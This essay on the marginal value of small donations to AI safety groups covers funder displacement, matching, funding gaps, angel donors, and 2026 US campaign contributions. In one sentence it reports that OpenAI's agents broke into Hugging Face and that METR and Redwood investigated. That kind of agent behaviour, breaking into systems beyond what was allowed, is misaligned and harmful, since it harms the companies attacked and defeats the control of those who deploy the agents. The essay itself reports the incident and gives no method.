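By 2021 donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruist causes, and some people with ordinary incomes wondered whether their gifts still made a difference. Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, argued that each dollar they gave could do roughly as much good as a dollar from a large funder. His example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which had just received $11 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

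If someone gives the centre $1,000, its budget may grow by $1,000, and the gift then does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy gives the centre $1,000 less next time and spends that money on another project it thinks is worth funding. Todd expected a mixture of the two. Either way, the gift does about as much good as one of Open Philanthropy's marginal grants.

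In the formula, this assumes that c = m, so the bracket is zero and V does not depend on d. A donor with little spare time can choose a grantee from the foundation's grants database and benefit from the work of its full-time researchers.

Todd also argued that the new money had lowered the marginal value of donations only modestly. GiveWell measures charities against giving cash to very poor people. Its marginal grants had been about 10 times as good as cash, and Open Philanthropy expected them to fall to 7 or 8 times. He had no comparable figure for AI safety and relied on his impression that even the Long-Term Future Fund's weakest recent grants looked good.

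Commenters on the post disputed that c stays close to m. One pointed out that a research group spends most of its money on salaries, so once it has hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, or everyone its managers can supervise, the next dollar may do far less than the last. Todd replied that almost any organisation can find a use for 1% more money, and that the value of extra money declines gradually across the whole field. He is probably right about a group with a varied budget, but the commenter's description better fits a research group with nobody good left to hire.

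Another commenter thought that topping up a grant might do more good than the large funder's last dollar. If Open Philanthropy stopped at $11 million because it didn't want to dominate the centre, rather than because it had run out of good uses for the money, c is higher than m. Todd agreed that this was plausible but thought the difference would be small.

### The red-team critique

Another writer soon answered Todd on the Effective Altruism Forum with a red-team post, which is written to find the weak points in an argument. The writer began by arguing that if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded a project, a small donor should wonder why, and if it has, the project probably has all the money it can use.

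The critic then considered what happens to the money a small donation saves Open Philanthropy. Todd's argument works if the foundation spends a fixed sum each year, because a dollar it saves on one group goes to another. It fails if the foundation funds every project above a certain standard, because those projects are already paid for and the saved dollar goes unspent. It also fails if staff time is the limit, because a spare dollar doesn't give staff more time to investigate grants.

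The critic thought the staff-time version most likely and could cite Todd's own post, in which he estimated that the community was giving away only about 1% of its capital a year, mainly because grantmaking and research hadn't caught up with the money. If that is right, m is close to zero for a displaced dollar, and so is V when d = −1, because the donation in effect just leaves Dustin Moskovitz with more money.

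Todd replied that large donors will eventually spend the money they have in the bank, so an extra dollar lets them fund slightly weaker projects later. In his example, an imaginary group of donors has $10 billion. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar and the next $10 billion does 100, so the group's money averages 190. If small donors add $1 million, it does 100 units per dollar, the same as the large donors' last dollar. But if a new donor adds another $10 billion, it averages only 19, because $9 billion of it goes to projects that do 10 units per dollar.

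The numbers are invented, but they support Todd's view of small gifts. They also show how far m could fall if a lot of money arrives at once, as it may after Anthropic's listing.

A commenter objected that waiting makes little sense for AI. A poverty charity can spend next year's money almost as well as this year's, but safety money still unspent when somebody builds very powerful AI may be useless. Private spending on AI research had grown by 27% a year since 2015, and the commenter doubted that work on safety had kept pace.

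This objection is weaker than it was in 2021, because Coefficient Giving now spends much faster, and its AI grants may more than double this year. But the critic's point about staff time still applies. Coefficient said in a May recruiting post that the whole field is short of grantmakers, so a dollar that a small donor saves it may well go unspent for some time.

### Does Coefficient Giving stop at half of a budget?

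The more hopeful reading of the critique was that large funders in effect match small donations. If a large funder will supply at most half of a group's budget but would like to give more, each dollar from elsewhere lets it add another. In general, a funder that limits itself to a share s of the budget adds s/(1 − s) dollars for each outside dollar. A limit of one-half gives d = +1, two-thirds gives +2 and four-fifths gives +4. With c = 1.5 and m = 1, those limits make a donated dollar worth 2, 2.5 and 3.5.

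GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) reports that GiveWell and Good Ventures both thought GiveWell shouldn't get too much of its own budget from the foundation. Open Philanthropy later said it typically avoided supplying more than half of a group's funding, so that the group wouldn't depend too heavily on one donor.

Open Philanthropy never treated half of a grantee's budget as a strict limit. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, said on 80,000 Hours' podcast that going above half only made the organisation nervous. It already did so for many effective altruist groups and sometimes paid 95%. For some grants, it estimated how much money all the possible donors had and paid in proportion to its share of that total, which had often been about two-thirds. Karnofsky thought each dollar from an outside donor added some money, but less than a dollar. Todd was equally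 cautious, because Open Philanthropy might pay for the whole budget if it liked the work enough.

By December 2024, a single donor often supplied 80% of the funding for groups that Good Ventures was willing to fund, so half is no longer accurate even as a rule of thumb for that share. There is still a preference for more than one funder. A donor who expects Coefficient to add a dollar for each dollar they give will usually overestimate the effect of their donation.

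You can't infer d from a high share either. Coefficient might supply 80% of a budget because it limits itself to that share and gives more only when others do (d = +4), because it chose a fixed sum (d = 0), or because it covers whatever the group can't raise elsewhere (d = −1). The group's accounts would look the same in all three cases.

### How large funders have reacted

The best record of a large funder choosing how to respond to individual donors comes from global health. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three policies for Good Ventures' grants to GiveWell's recommended charities. Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given in December and fill the remaining gaps in February (d = −1), match each individual's dollar (d = +1), or pay a fair share regardless of what others gave (d = 0).

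GiveWell rejected having Good Ventures fill the gaps because donors who understood the policy would have a reason to stop giving. It rejected matching because individuals would then decide how much Good Ventures gave and where. It recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, half of a set of good funding gaps and enough to cover the $24.9 million that GiveWell considered essential.

A fixed share only guarantees d = 0 for one year, because a donor who fills part of a gap also shrinks the large funder's half of it the next year. The donor's money adds to the total only to the extent that the gap would otherwise have disappeared unfilled, for example because a good candidate took another job. If a share x of unfilled gaps disappears each year, the part of a gift that is really new money is x / (1 − (1 − x)/2). With c = 1.5 and m = 1 as before:

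| Unfilled gaps that disappear each year | New money per $100 donated | d | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18 | −0.82 | 1.09 |
| 25% | $40 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| 50% | $67 | −0.33 | 1.33 |

Good researchers get other offers and policy debates move on, so funding gaps in AI safety probably disappear faster than those for malaria nets. That would make splitting less of a problem for AI safety donors, though nobody seems to have measured how fast the gaps disappear.

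Good Ventures abandoned the half share in 2016 and began to give from a budget that didn't depend on the size of the funding gaps. GiveWell estimated that more than $100 million of very strong opportunities at its top charities went unfunded that year, partly because GiveWell expected less from Good Ventures. Donors to those charities could therefore be fairly confident that their money was additional.

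Even then, it was unclear whether displacement would have been bad. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that the foundation's last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, though he called this guess very tentative and unstable. He imagined four independent developments, such as a large need for work on AI risk, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and 34% of 5 is 1.7. If c = 1 and m = 1.7, a fully displaced gift does 70% more good than one that adds money.

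Hoffman reached the opposite view of m in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He reasoned that unless big funders get better results because of their size, they must be well into diminishing returns, so a dollar from a small donor with equally good judgement should easily do more good than their last dollar. Even the people who spend the money therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate m.

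The clearest AI safety case involves the Long-Term Future Fund. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million each for that fund and a sister fund for building the effective altruism movement. Nominally, d = +2. But Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other grants in the same area, so with c = 1.5 and m = 1 a donated dollar was worth 2.5, not 4.5. For a donor who thought the fund did less good than Open Philanthropy's other grants, the match made donating less valuable. With c = 0.8, V is only 0.4.

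The announcement promised the same thing to donors to the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund, but by 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund's match was full. Open Philanthropy had paid its maximum and would probably have done so without any one donor, so d is roughly 0 for each of that fund's donors. The sister fund had used only $1.3 million of its match, and its staff didn't expect to reach the cap by the end of January, so an extra dollar there brought in two more.

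Open Philanthropy also knew that its offer would leave a gap. At the current rate of donations, calebp expected the Long-Term Future Fund to fall about $640,000 a month short of what it could use well, even with the match. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had invited grantees who lost their funding to apply to it. The same funder may replace missing money one year and refuse to the next, and other foundations may decide case by case. The Mulago Foundation's *Do They Still Need Our Money?* describes a funder outside AI that usually supports a group for as long as it makes convincing progress, and has had to decide what to do when someone else makes a very large gift.

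Economists study a related effect called crowding out, usually by testing whether private donors give less to a charity after it receives a government grant. That is the reaction of many small donors to one large donor, so the results can't provide a value for d.

Crowding out can also happen inside a charity. Suppose a nonprofit spends $500,000 of its general funds on testing AI models, and a donor gives $20,000 for that work only. The nonprofit can move $20,000 of its general funds to other work and keep its testing budget the same. As GiveWell points out, an earmarked gift is sure to raise a programme's budget only if it is larger than the general funds the charity was going to spend on that programme.

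### When the choice of charity matters

Suppose a donor is choosing between charity A, where c = 1.5, and charity B, where c = 0.7. The large funder's last dollar does 1 unit of good, and the funder would react the same way to a gift to either charity.

| Large funder's reaction | Value at A | Value at B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by the full amount (d = −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cuts its grant by half as much (d = −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
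| Doesn't react (d = 0) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Adds a dollar for each dollar (d = +1) | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The difference is always (1 + d) times the gap between the two charities, because 1 + d is the number of dollars that actually reach the charity. The choice between two groups hardly matters if Coefficient Giving will top both up to their targets whatever happens. The value of the donation then depends on m, so a donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement can give to either group, while one who thinks it spends its last dollar badly, or too late, should avoid both.

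A donor's choice to give matters a great deal for groups that large funders can't or won't support, which the next section covers. It also matters for a group whose grant is already fixed. BlueDot Impact received a three-year grant in 2025, so a gift to it in 2026 can't reduce the current grant, though money still in the bank at renewal might reduce the next one. A donor can ask a nonprofit whether its main grant is settled and what the funder looks at when renewing it. Open Philanthropy (2024) published a list of groups that its staff suggested to individual donors, and being on such a list is another clue that a group could use outside money.

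Since d differs from group to group, the charity that uses money best isn't always the best place to give. A gift to a charity with c = 1.2 and a fixed grant is worth 1.2, while a gift to one with c = 1.5 is worth only 1 if its funder will cut its grant by the amount of the gift. If money from Anthropic's employees and founders pushes m down to 0.5, the first gift is still worth 1.2, but the second is worth 0.5.

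## What large funders do not fund and individuals can

A gift doesn't displace other funding if no large funder would have paid for the project. In 2024, two people who knew Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) well listed the kinds of projects they thought this applied to.

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer and long-time donor, wrote the earlier list. Open Philanthropy helped fund his work on detecting new pathogens, and he thought highly of its choices. He thought independent donors had an advantage in subjects that Good Ventures had dropped, projects that could embarrass the foundation or its other grantees, and gifts to politicians, which US law caps per person. They could also support advocacy that would look worse with a billionaire behind it, and political work abroad, where money from a US foundation may be illegal or backfire. He concluded that donors funding something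 Open Philanthropy would gladly fund should ideally find something better.

Levin (2024), who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, made a similar argument that December in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*. He also pointed to work that large funders can't find, assess or pay for quickly enough, and to groups that would be weaker if one funder supplied most of their budget. He was giving his own opinion, and several senior colleagues had argued with him about it.

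Neither man had made much use of these advantages. Kaufman admitted that his family had mostly given to pooled funds, because comparing projects is a lot of work and he and his wife both have full-time jobs. Levin was saving for a five-figure gift in a later year, because he kept finding good projects that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund, or couldn't fund in time.

The field now has far more money. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 451* that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered". His main exceptions were candidates and partisan groups, which the next section covers. Some of the other gaps on the two lists have closed much more than others.

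### Topics that Good Ventures left

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a few topics and, by default, would not expand into new causes. The topics made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had time for, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It didn't name the topics, but people in the field identified them as wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

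Moskovitz explained in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had enough money, but that unusual grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, because outsiders held him responsible for them. He had once proposed giving a large sum to an independent regrantor, but his staff convinced him that critics would blame him anyway. He said people in San Francisco associated him with Chesa Boudin, a district attorney he hadn't voted for. The only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

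Someone who gives $5,000 from her salary doesn't have this problem. But the exits took little money out of AI safety. McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, so a loss of under 10% would have been at most about $6 million a year. The refusal to enter new subjects probably mattered more. Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), guessed that groups outside Good Ventures' limits could reach only a quarter of the philanthropic money. He estimated that in that SFF round they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups.

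Digital minds is the clearest example of a funding gap that has since narrowed. According to a reply under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the research group Rethink Priorities had probably lost significant money for work on digital sentience. It had replaced some of that money but had no long-term commitments. In October 2025 Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving wrote that Good Ventures was open to funding digital minds work again, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Longview has since offered grants for organisations and fellowships for researchers and career changers in its *New round of digital minds funding opportunities*.

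Coefficient Giving also depends less on Moskovitz and Tuna's preferences than it used to. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, their foundation. A project that the couple don't want to be responsible for may still get a grant from other donors through the same staff.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, is a harder case. Its head, Oliver Habryka, said that Good Ventures had stopped funding it, and the thread about lost funding also records this. Its new platform, Lightcone Commons, has decided the grants in its first round. If that round pays out about $45 million, the platform's 5% fee would bring in roughly $2.25 million. Lightcone may still want donations, but it may not be as short of money as it was in 2024.

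### Work that has to look independent

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). In September, the writer Kevin Bass attacked METR on similar grounds, arguing that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund the organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats his claims without checking them. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

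Individual donors can't do much about METR's dependence on large funders, because METR announced $71 million of new commitments in six months. A thousand people giving $1,000 each would add 1.4% to that. Individual donors can make more difference to small groups. Suppose one funder pays 80% of a group's budget and keeps its grant the same. To reduce that funder's share to half, other donors would have to add $3 million if the budget is $5 million, or $300,000 if it is $500,000. Ten people giving $30,000 each could provide the smaller amount.

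This would let the group publish something its main funder disliked and still pay most of its staff. It would do less to satisfy hostile outsiders. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an attack in a student newspaper, linked one advocacy group to effective altruism through SFF and the Future of Life Institute rather than Coefficient Giving. It linked another through its leaders' old jobs and personal political donations. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who places organisations tied to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Ten donors who all belong to the movement won't persuade anyone who reasons this way, though a gift from someone with no connection to it might.

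In 2024 Todd thought there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He suggested that people support groups in their own country, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Jan Beckers' €50 million and Macroscopic's money may have made local funding easier to find in Europe, but a think tank in a country with no large local funder still has few alternatives to individual donors.

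Neither list mentions funding that doesn't depend on AI share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), of Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both have much of their wealth in AI. He asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Doctors who give monthly could continue through such a crash. They give far too little to replace the lost money, but they could keep a few small groups open.

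### Critics of the funder or of AI companies

Research on gaps in the field suggests that advocacy deserves more money. Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities in *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* and found that too few people work on getting governments and companies to adopt what researchers recommend. He already leaned towards advocacy. When he reviewed policy groups to decide where to give his own money, in *Where I am donating in 2024*, he was most optimistic about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI.

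MIRI is no longer a critic that only small donors will support, since Moskovitz gave it $10 million, but PauseAI US, which has no grant from Coefficient Giving, still fits that description.

Even people who share PauseAI US's worries disagree about whether to fund it. A commenter under Dickens' post argued that it was bad at avoiding actions that could backfire, that donations to it did more harm than good, and that PauseAI Global was a better choice. The two organisations have since split on bad terms. Alexander sides with PauseAI Global but still lists joining PauseAI US as an option for Americans who can tolerate its flaws.

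A donor can partly test the commenter's complaint by checking whether the group's public statements are accurate. A group that exaggerates is a poor choice, regardless of why a large funder turned it down.

### Grants that are too small or too urgent

Large funders say they don't want to make very small grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, put the usual size of a first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year. Smaller projects "should ideally be funded by other funders", though applicants could still apply if those funders had rejected them. Staff preferred applicants working with an established institution to independent researchers. When the call closed, staff moved more of their time to looking for important gaps themselves. Open Philanthropy had earlier explained, in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group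 funding*, that it often wanted to move small-grants programmes elsewhere, and gave student groups as an example of work that took a lot of energy to fund well.

Other funders now fill part of this gap. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants and grantmaking.ai's 2026 round both went to small projects. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the AI company's model-training service. Students and engineers who want to run a quick experiment therefore have better funding options than in 2024, even though the Long-Term Future Fund has closed.

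Funding is probably scarcest for projects that need between about $50,000 and $200,000 a year. These are teams of one or two people who have finished a first experiment and now need salaries, but are too small for a large foundation. Lightcone Commons may fund some of them. Someone earning to give could pay for half of such a team alone, and would learn a good deal about it by doing so.

Speed is a weaker argument for individual giving than it was. Coefficient Giving aimed to answer a first enquiry within three weeks and a full proposal within another three, though most applicants heard sooner, and its investigation began only after that. This was too slow for an event a month away. But BlueDot and Manifund move much faster, and Manifund has said it can send money in about a week. Levin lists events, individual projects and career changes as cases where speed matters, but names no project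 that failed because a grant came late.

The donor also needs cash. One holder of OpenAI shares commented on Todd's 2024 post that the post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more stock than planned so they could give quickly. OpenAI arranges such sales only every year or two. Most of Anthropic's staff will face a similar limit on selling until spring.

### Angel donors

Todd also described a role he called the "angel donor", after the angel investors who put small sums into companies before venture capitalists will. The donor finds a new group, pays for its first months, and introduces it to a large funder once it has something to show. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000, because its staff were so busy.

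The best-documented success is Timaeus, which four Manifund regrantors helped to start years before Coefficient Giving funded its successor. The regrantors were spending other people's money, so they contributed their judgement rather than their savings. Nobody has published a list of failures among such grants, so the success rate is unknown.

A donor can still work out what success rate would be good enough. Suppose an angel donor gives a new group $50,000, and a large funder later gives it $3 million a year. Suppose also that a dollar does 1.5 units of good at the new group and 1 unit at the large funder's weakest grant. If the angel's gift lets the group start a year sooner, it adds 1.5 million units. The same $50,000 would have done 50,000 units as part of the large funder's budget. The angel therefore does more good if more than one gift in 30 succeeds, even if the others achieve nothing.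 If a dollar does only 1.1 units at the new group, more than one in six must succeed.

Large funders now compete for these groups. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, invites people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. According to *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. Confident founders with a big plan no longer need an angel donor, but one may still help somebody who wants three months to test an idea before asking for millions.

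An angel donor also has to pick groups that a large funder could support later. If she backs a campaign that Good Ventures will never fund, nobody will take over the funding, and she should plan to keep paying or help the group find many more donors like herself.

### People the donor knows

Individuals sometimes know things that grantmakers can't learn from an application, such as whether a founder finishes projects or treats colleagues well. They will keep this advantage as more money arrives, and regrantors rely on it too. Kaufman considered putting it on his list but left it out because he thought, though not strongly, that turning so many friendships and working relationships into possible grants does more harm than good overall.

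Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in a comment on Levin's post. He was nervous about what happens in a community when people grant money to those they also work and socialise with. Levin agreed that donors should discount such gifts heavily, and suggested they use their professional knowledge to fund people who aren't their friends, such as strangers pursuing a promising line of research thousands of miles away.

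The person behind Sentinel, a small project on catastrophic risks, was frustrated that so few donors funded unusual work outside AI. They considered starting a donor circle to fill the gap, but saw an obvious conflict of interest, because their own project would be a natural recipient.

### What it costs to be a small donor

Researching a small gift takes about as long as researching a large one. An engineer who earns $400,000 makes about $200 an hour. If she spends 50 hours choosing where to give $100,000, her time is worth $10,000, a tenth of the gift. If she gave $5,000, the same 50 hours would be worth twice the gift.

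Hiring an adviser is expensive at this scale. A former adviser to a family foundation guessed that one full-time person could serve 10 to 20 donors who each give $20,000 to $100,000 a year. If 15 clients give $60,000 each and the adviser costs $200,000, that cost equals 22% of the $900,000 they give. SoGive tried something like this but changed course because too few such donors wanted the service or would pay for it.

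Small donors also face a selection problem. Suppose each potential funder has a 20% chance of mistaking a bad project for a good one. If five funders consider the project independently, the chance that at least one likes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 20 funders, it is 99%. So a donor who is excited about a project that everyone else turned down may be the one who made the mistake. Hatfield-Dodds warned that work that is hard for large funders to support includes terrible options as well as great ones.

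How much a rejection should worry an individual donor depends on the reason for it. If Coefficient Giving declined because the project was too small, or because its money would have discredited the work, the rejection is little evidence about the project's quality. If its staff read the proposal closely and thought the plan wouldn't work, she needs to know something they didn't to justify funding it. Applicants often can't tell her the reason, because Coefficient Giving didn't plan to give feedback on most first enquiries to its governance call. She can ask the applicant who else considered the project, and ask them what they thought.

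## Giving to candidates, PACs and advocacy groups

US law limits how much one person can give to a candidate for Congress, so a billionaire cannot fund a candidate's campaign the way Coefficient Giving funds a research institute. For a 2026 primary, the limit was $3,500 per candidate, the same for an engineer as for Dustin Moskovitz.

### Limits, eligibility and disclosure

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. The FEC's *Contribution limits* gives the most that one person could donate in 2025–26:

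| Recipient | Limit |
|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election |
| PAC | $5,000 a year |
| State, district and local party committees | $10,000 a year combined |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year |
| Super PAC | None |

The candidate limit applied separately to the primary and the general election, so a donor could give $7,000 to a candidate who ran in both. According to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), the limit applied until election day, 3 November 2026. The FEC adjusts it for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new figure is due in 2027.

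Only US citizens and permanent residents may give. That excludes researchers and engineers who are in the country on work visas.

Campaigns have to report the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, and the FEC puts the reports online. ActBlue, a platform that processes online gifts to Democrats, reports smaller gifts too. PACs and super PACs also name their donors, but 501(c)(4) advocacy groups usually don't have to.

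### Why a campaign needs many donors

If 100 people each give $3,500, a campaign has $350,000 for its primary. A billionaire can give the campaign only $3,500. He can give the other $346,500 to a super PAC, but a super PAC can't plan its advertising with the campaign, and it pays more for television because US law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. A dollar given to the campaign is therefore usually more useful than a dollar given to the super PAC.

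Early donations also help a campaign before it spends them, because they show its strength. In October 2025, Eric Neyman, who has written about political giving for several years, asked AI safety supporters to back Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. One of Bores's rivals had raised $683,000 on his first day, and the headlines had established him as a serious candidate. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, guessed that 50–60% of the value of an early gift came from showing strength.

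Neyman therefore advised people to give $7,000 at the start. Half of that was for the general election, and a campaign that loses the primary usually has to return such money. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning, so the second $3,500 would cost a donor only $700 on average, yet all of it would count in the early fundraising totals.

Displacement is also much less of a problem here, since no foundation was going to fill the gap in Bores's budget. But a campaign still persuades fewer voters with each extra dollar.

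### The case for Alex Bores

Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a revised version in December 2025. Neyman called Bores's campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever seen.

Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on the campaign's first day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of attracting one more voter at $300. An extra 1,000 votes would then cost $300,000 and add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of winning, or about $188,000 a point. Neyman thought first-day money was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, which lowered the cost to $75,000 a point. He then raised that figure by 10% because a large fundraising total might provoke the AI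 industry into spending more against Bores.

His estimate of what a victory would be worth is much less solid. He guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI would be 5 points lower if the US government made wise decisions rather than unwise ones. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of those decisions, and Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office:

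5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

Congress has 535 members, so the average member has about 0.2% of its influence. The 2% figure assumes that Bores would have about ten times that much. A donor who expected him to have average influence would get an answer of 1 in 50,000.

Two months before the primary, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, but thought a donation now did less. He estimated that a gift of $3,500 would win about five votes, or $700 a vote, and raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points, roughly a quarter of its effect on the first day. The benefit of early money had gone, and outside groups had spent more than he expected.

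Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June by 35% to 39%, according to City & State (2026). If about 100,000 people voted, he lost by about 4,000 votes. At $700 a vote, closing the gap would have taken another $2.8 million, or 800 more people giving $3,500 each.

Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Donors therefore needed to ask how much better Bores would be than Lasher. Bores knew far more about AI, but valuing that difference at 2% of Congress seems too high.

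### The two super PAC networks

The industry spent against Bores. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others, wants light federal regulation of AI. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, less than half of what it had planned, and that 41 of its 48 candidates won. It also reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won, and that the group says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

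FEC filings differ somewhat from this account. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Five days before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. Since both groups mostly stayed out of the general election, Public First's own total probably includes issue advertising and other work that doesn't count as spending on candidates.

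The filings also have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

### Company money and individual money

Anthropic's money is separate from all this, although press reports often combine the two. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) advocacy group in the Public First network, in February 2026 (Anthropic 2026) and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Like other earmarked gifts, these may still free up the group's own money for other uses, including elections within legal limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

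Nobody knows how much ordinary AI safety donors gave to candidates, because FEC reports don't include donors' reasons for giving. Neyman asked people to donate to Bores through a special link so that the campaign would know they cared about AI safety. Public First spent about $15 million on Bores's behalf. Matching that would have taken nearly 4,300 people giving $3,500 each.

Individual donors had a better result in San Francisco. The governor vetoed California state senator Scott Wiener's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Wiener later got another AI law passed. Two days after his post on Bores, Neyman recommended Wiener in *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*. He suggested giving the full $7,000 because the top two candidates in a California primary advance to the general election regardless of party, so the November race could be competitive.

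Wiener won 41% in the June primary, ahead of Connie Chan with about 29% and Saikat Chakrabarti with nearly 15% (Rodríguez 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Chakrabarti had spent more than $8 million (48 Hills 2026, *Chan and Wiener will face off in November*). Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. In November, with a little over half the votes counted, Wiener led Chan by 55% to 44% (Torrez and Seldon 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Chan conceded but expected the margin to shrink.

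Wiener's lead was so large that the last donations to him probably didn't change the result. Early donations may have helped make him the favourite, which mattered more once Nancy Pelosi, who was giving up the seat, endorsed Chan.

### What campaign money buys

The 2026 results don't show that super PAC money wins elections. Candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the day after the vote, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (Citizens Union, 2025) found that $46 million of super PAC spending in New York City's 2025 primary also mostly failed.

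These results don't show that the money was useless either, because groups often spend most on candidates who are at risk of losing. Two AI-linked committees put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, in the last weeks of the campaign. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, but she might have lost by more without the money. Democrats also won control of Congress in the same election, so many of the Republicans the super PACs backed were running in a bad year for their party.

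Money may have more effect in primaries, where voters can't choose by party and may not recognise the names. Leading the Future concentrated on them for this reason. The best example on the safety side is Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First PAC, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But she was the incumbent, and incumbents usually win.

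Bores's race is a reason to be cautious about estimates of the cost per vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that pro-safety PACs spent $19 million supporting him. At $700 a vote, that would have won him about 27,000 votes, most of the 35,000 he would have received if 100,000 people voted. The money almost certainly won him far fewer. Super PAC money is less useful than a campaign's own, but Neyman's estimate for the campaign's money may be too optimistic as well. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, who was already the favourite, so we can't tell from the result what either AI network achieved.

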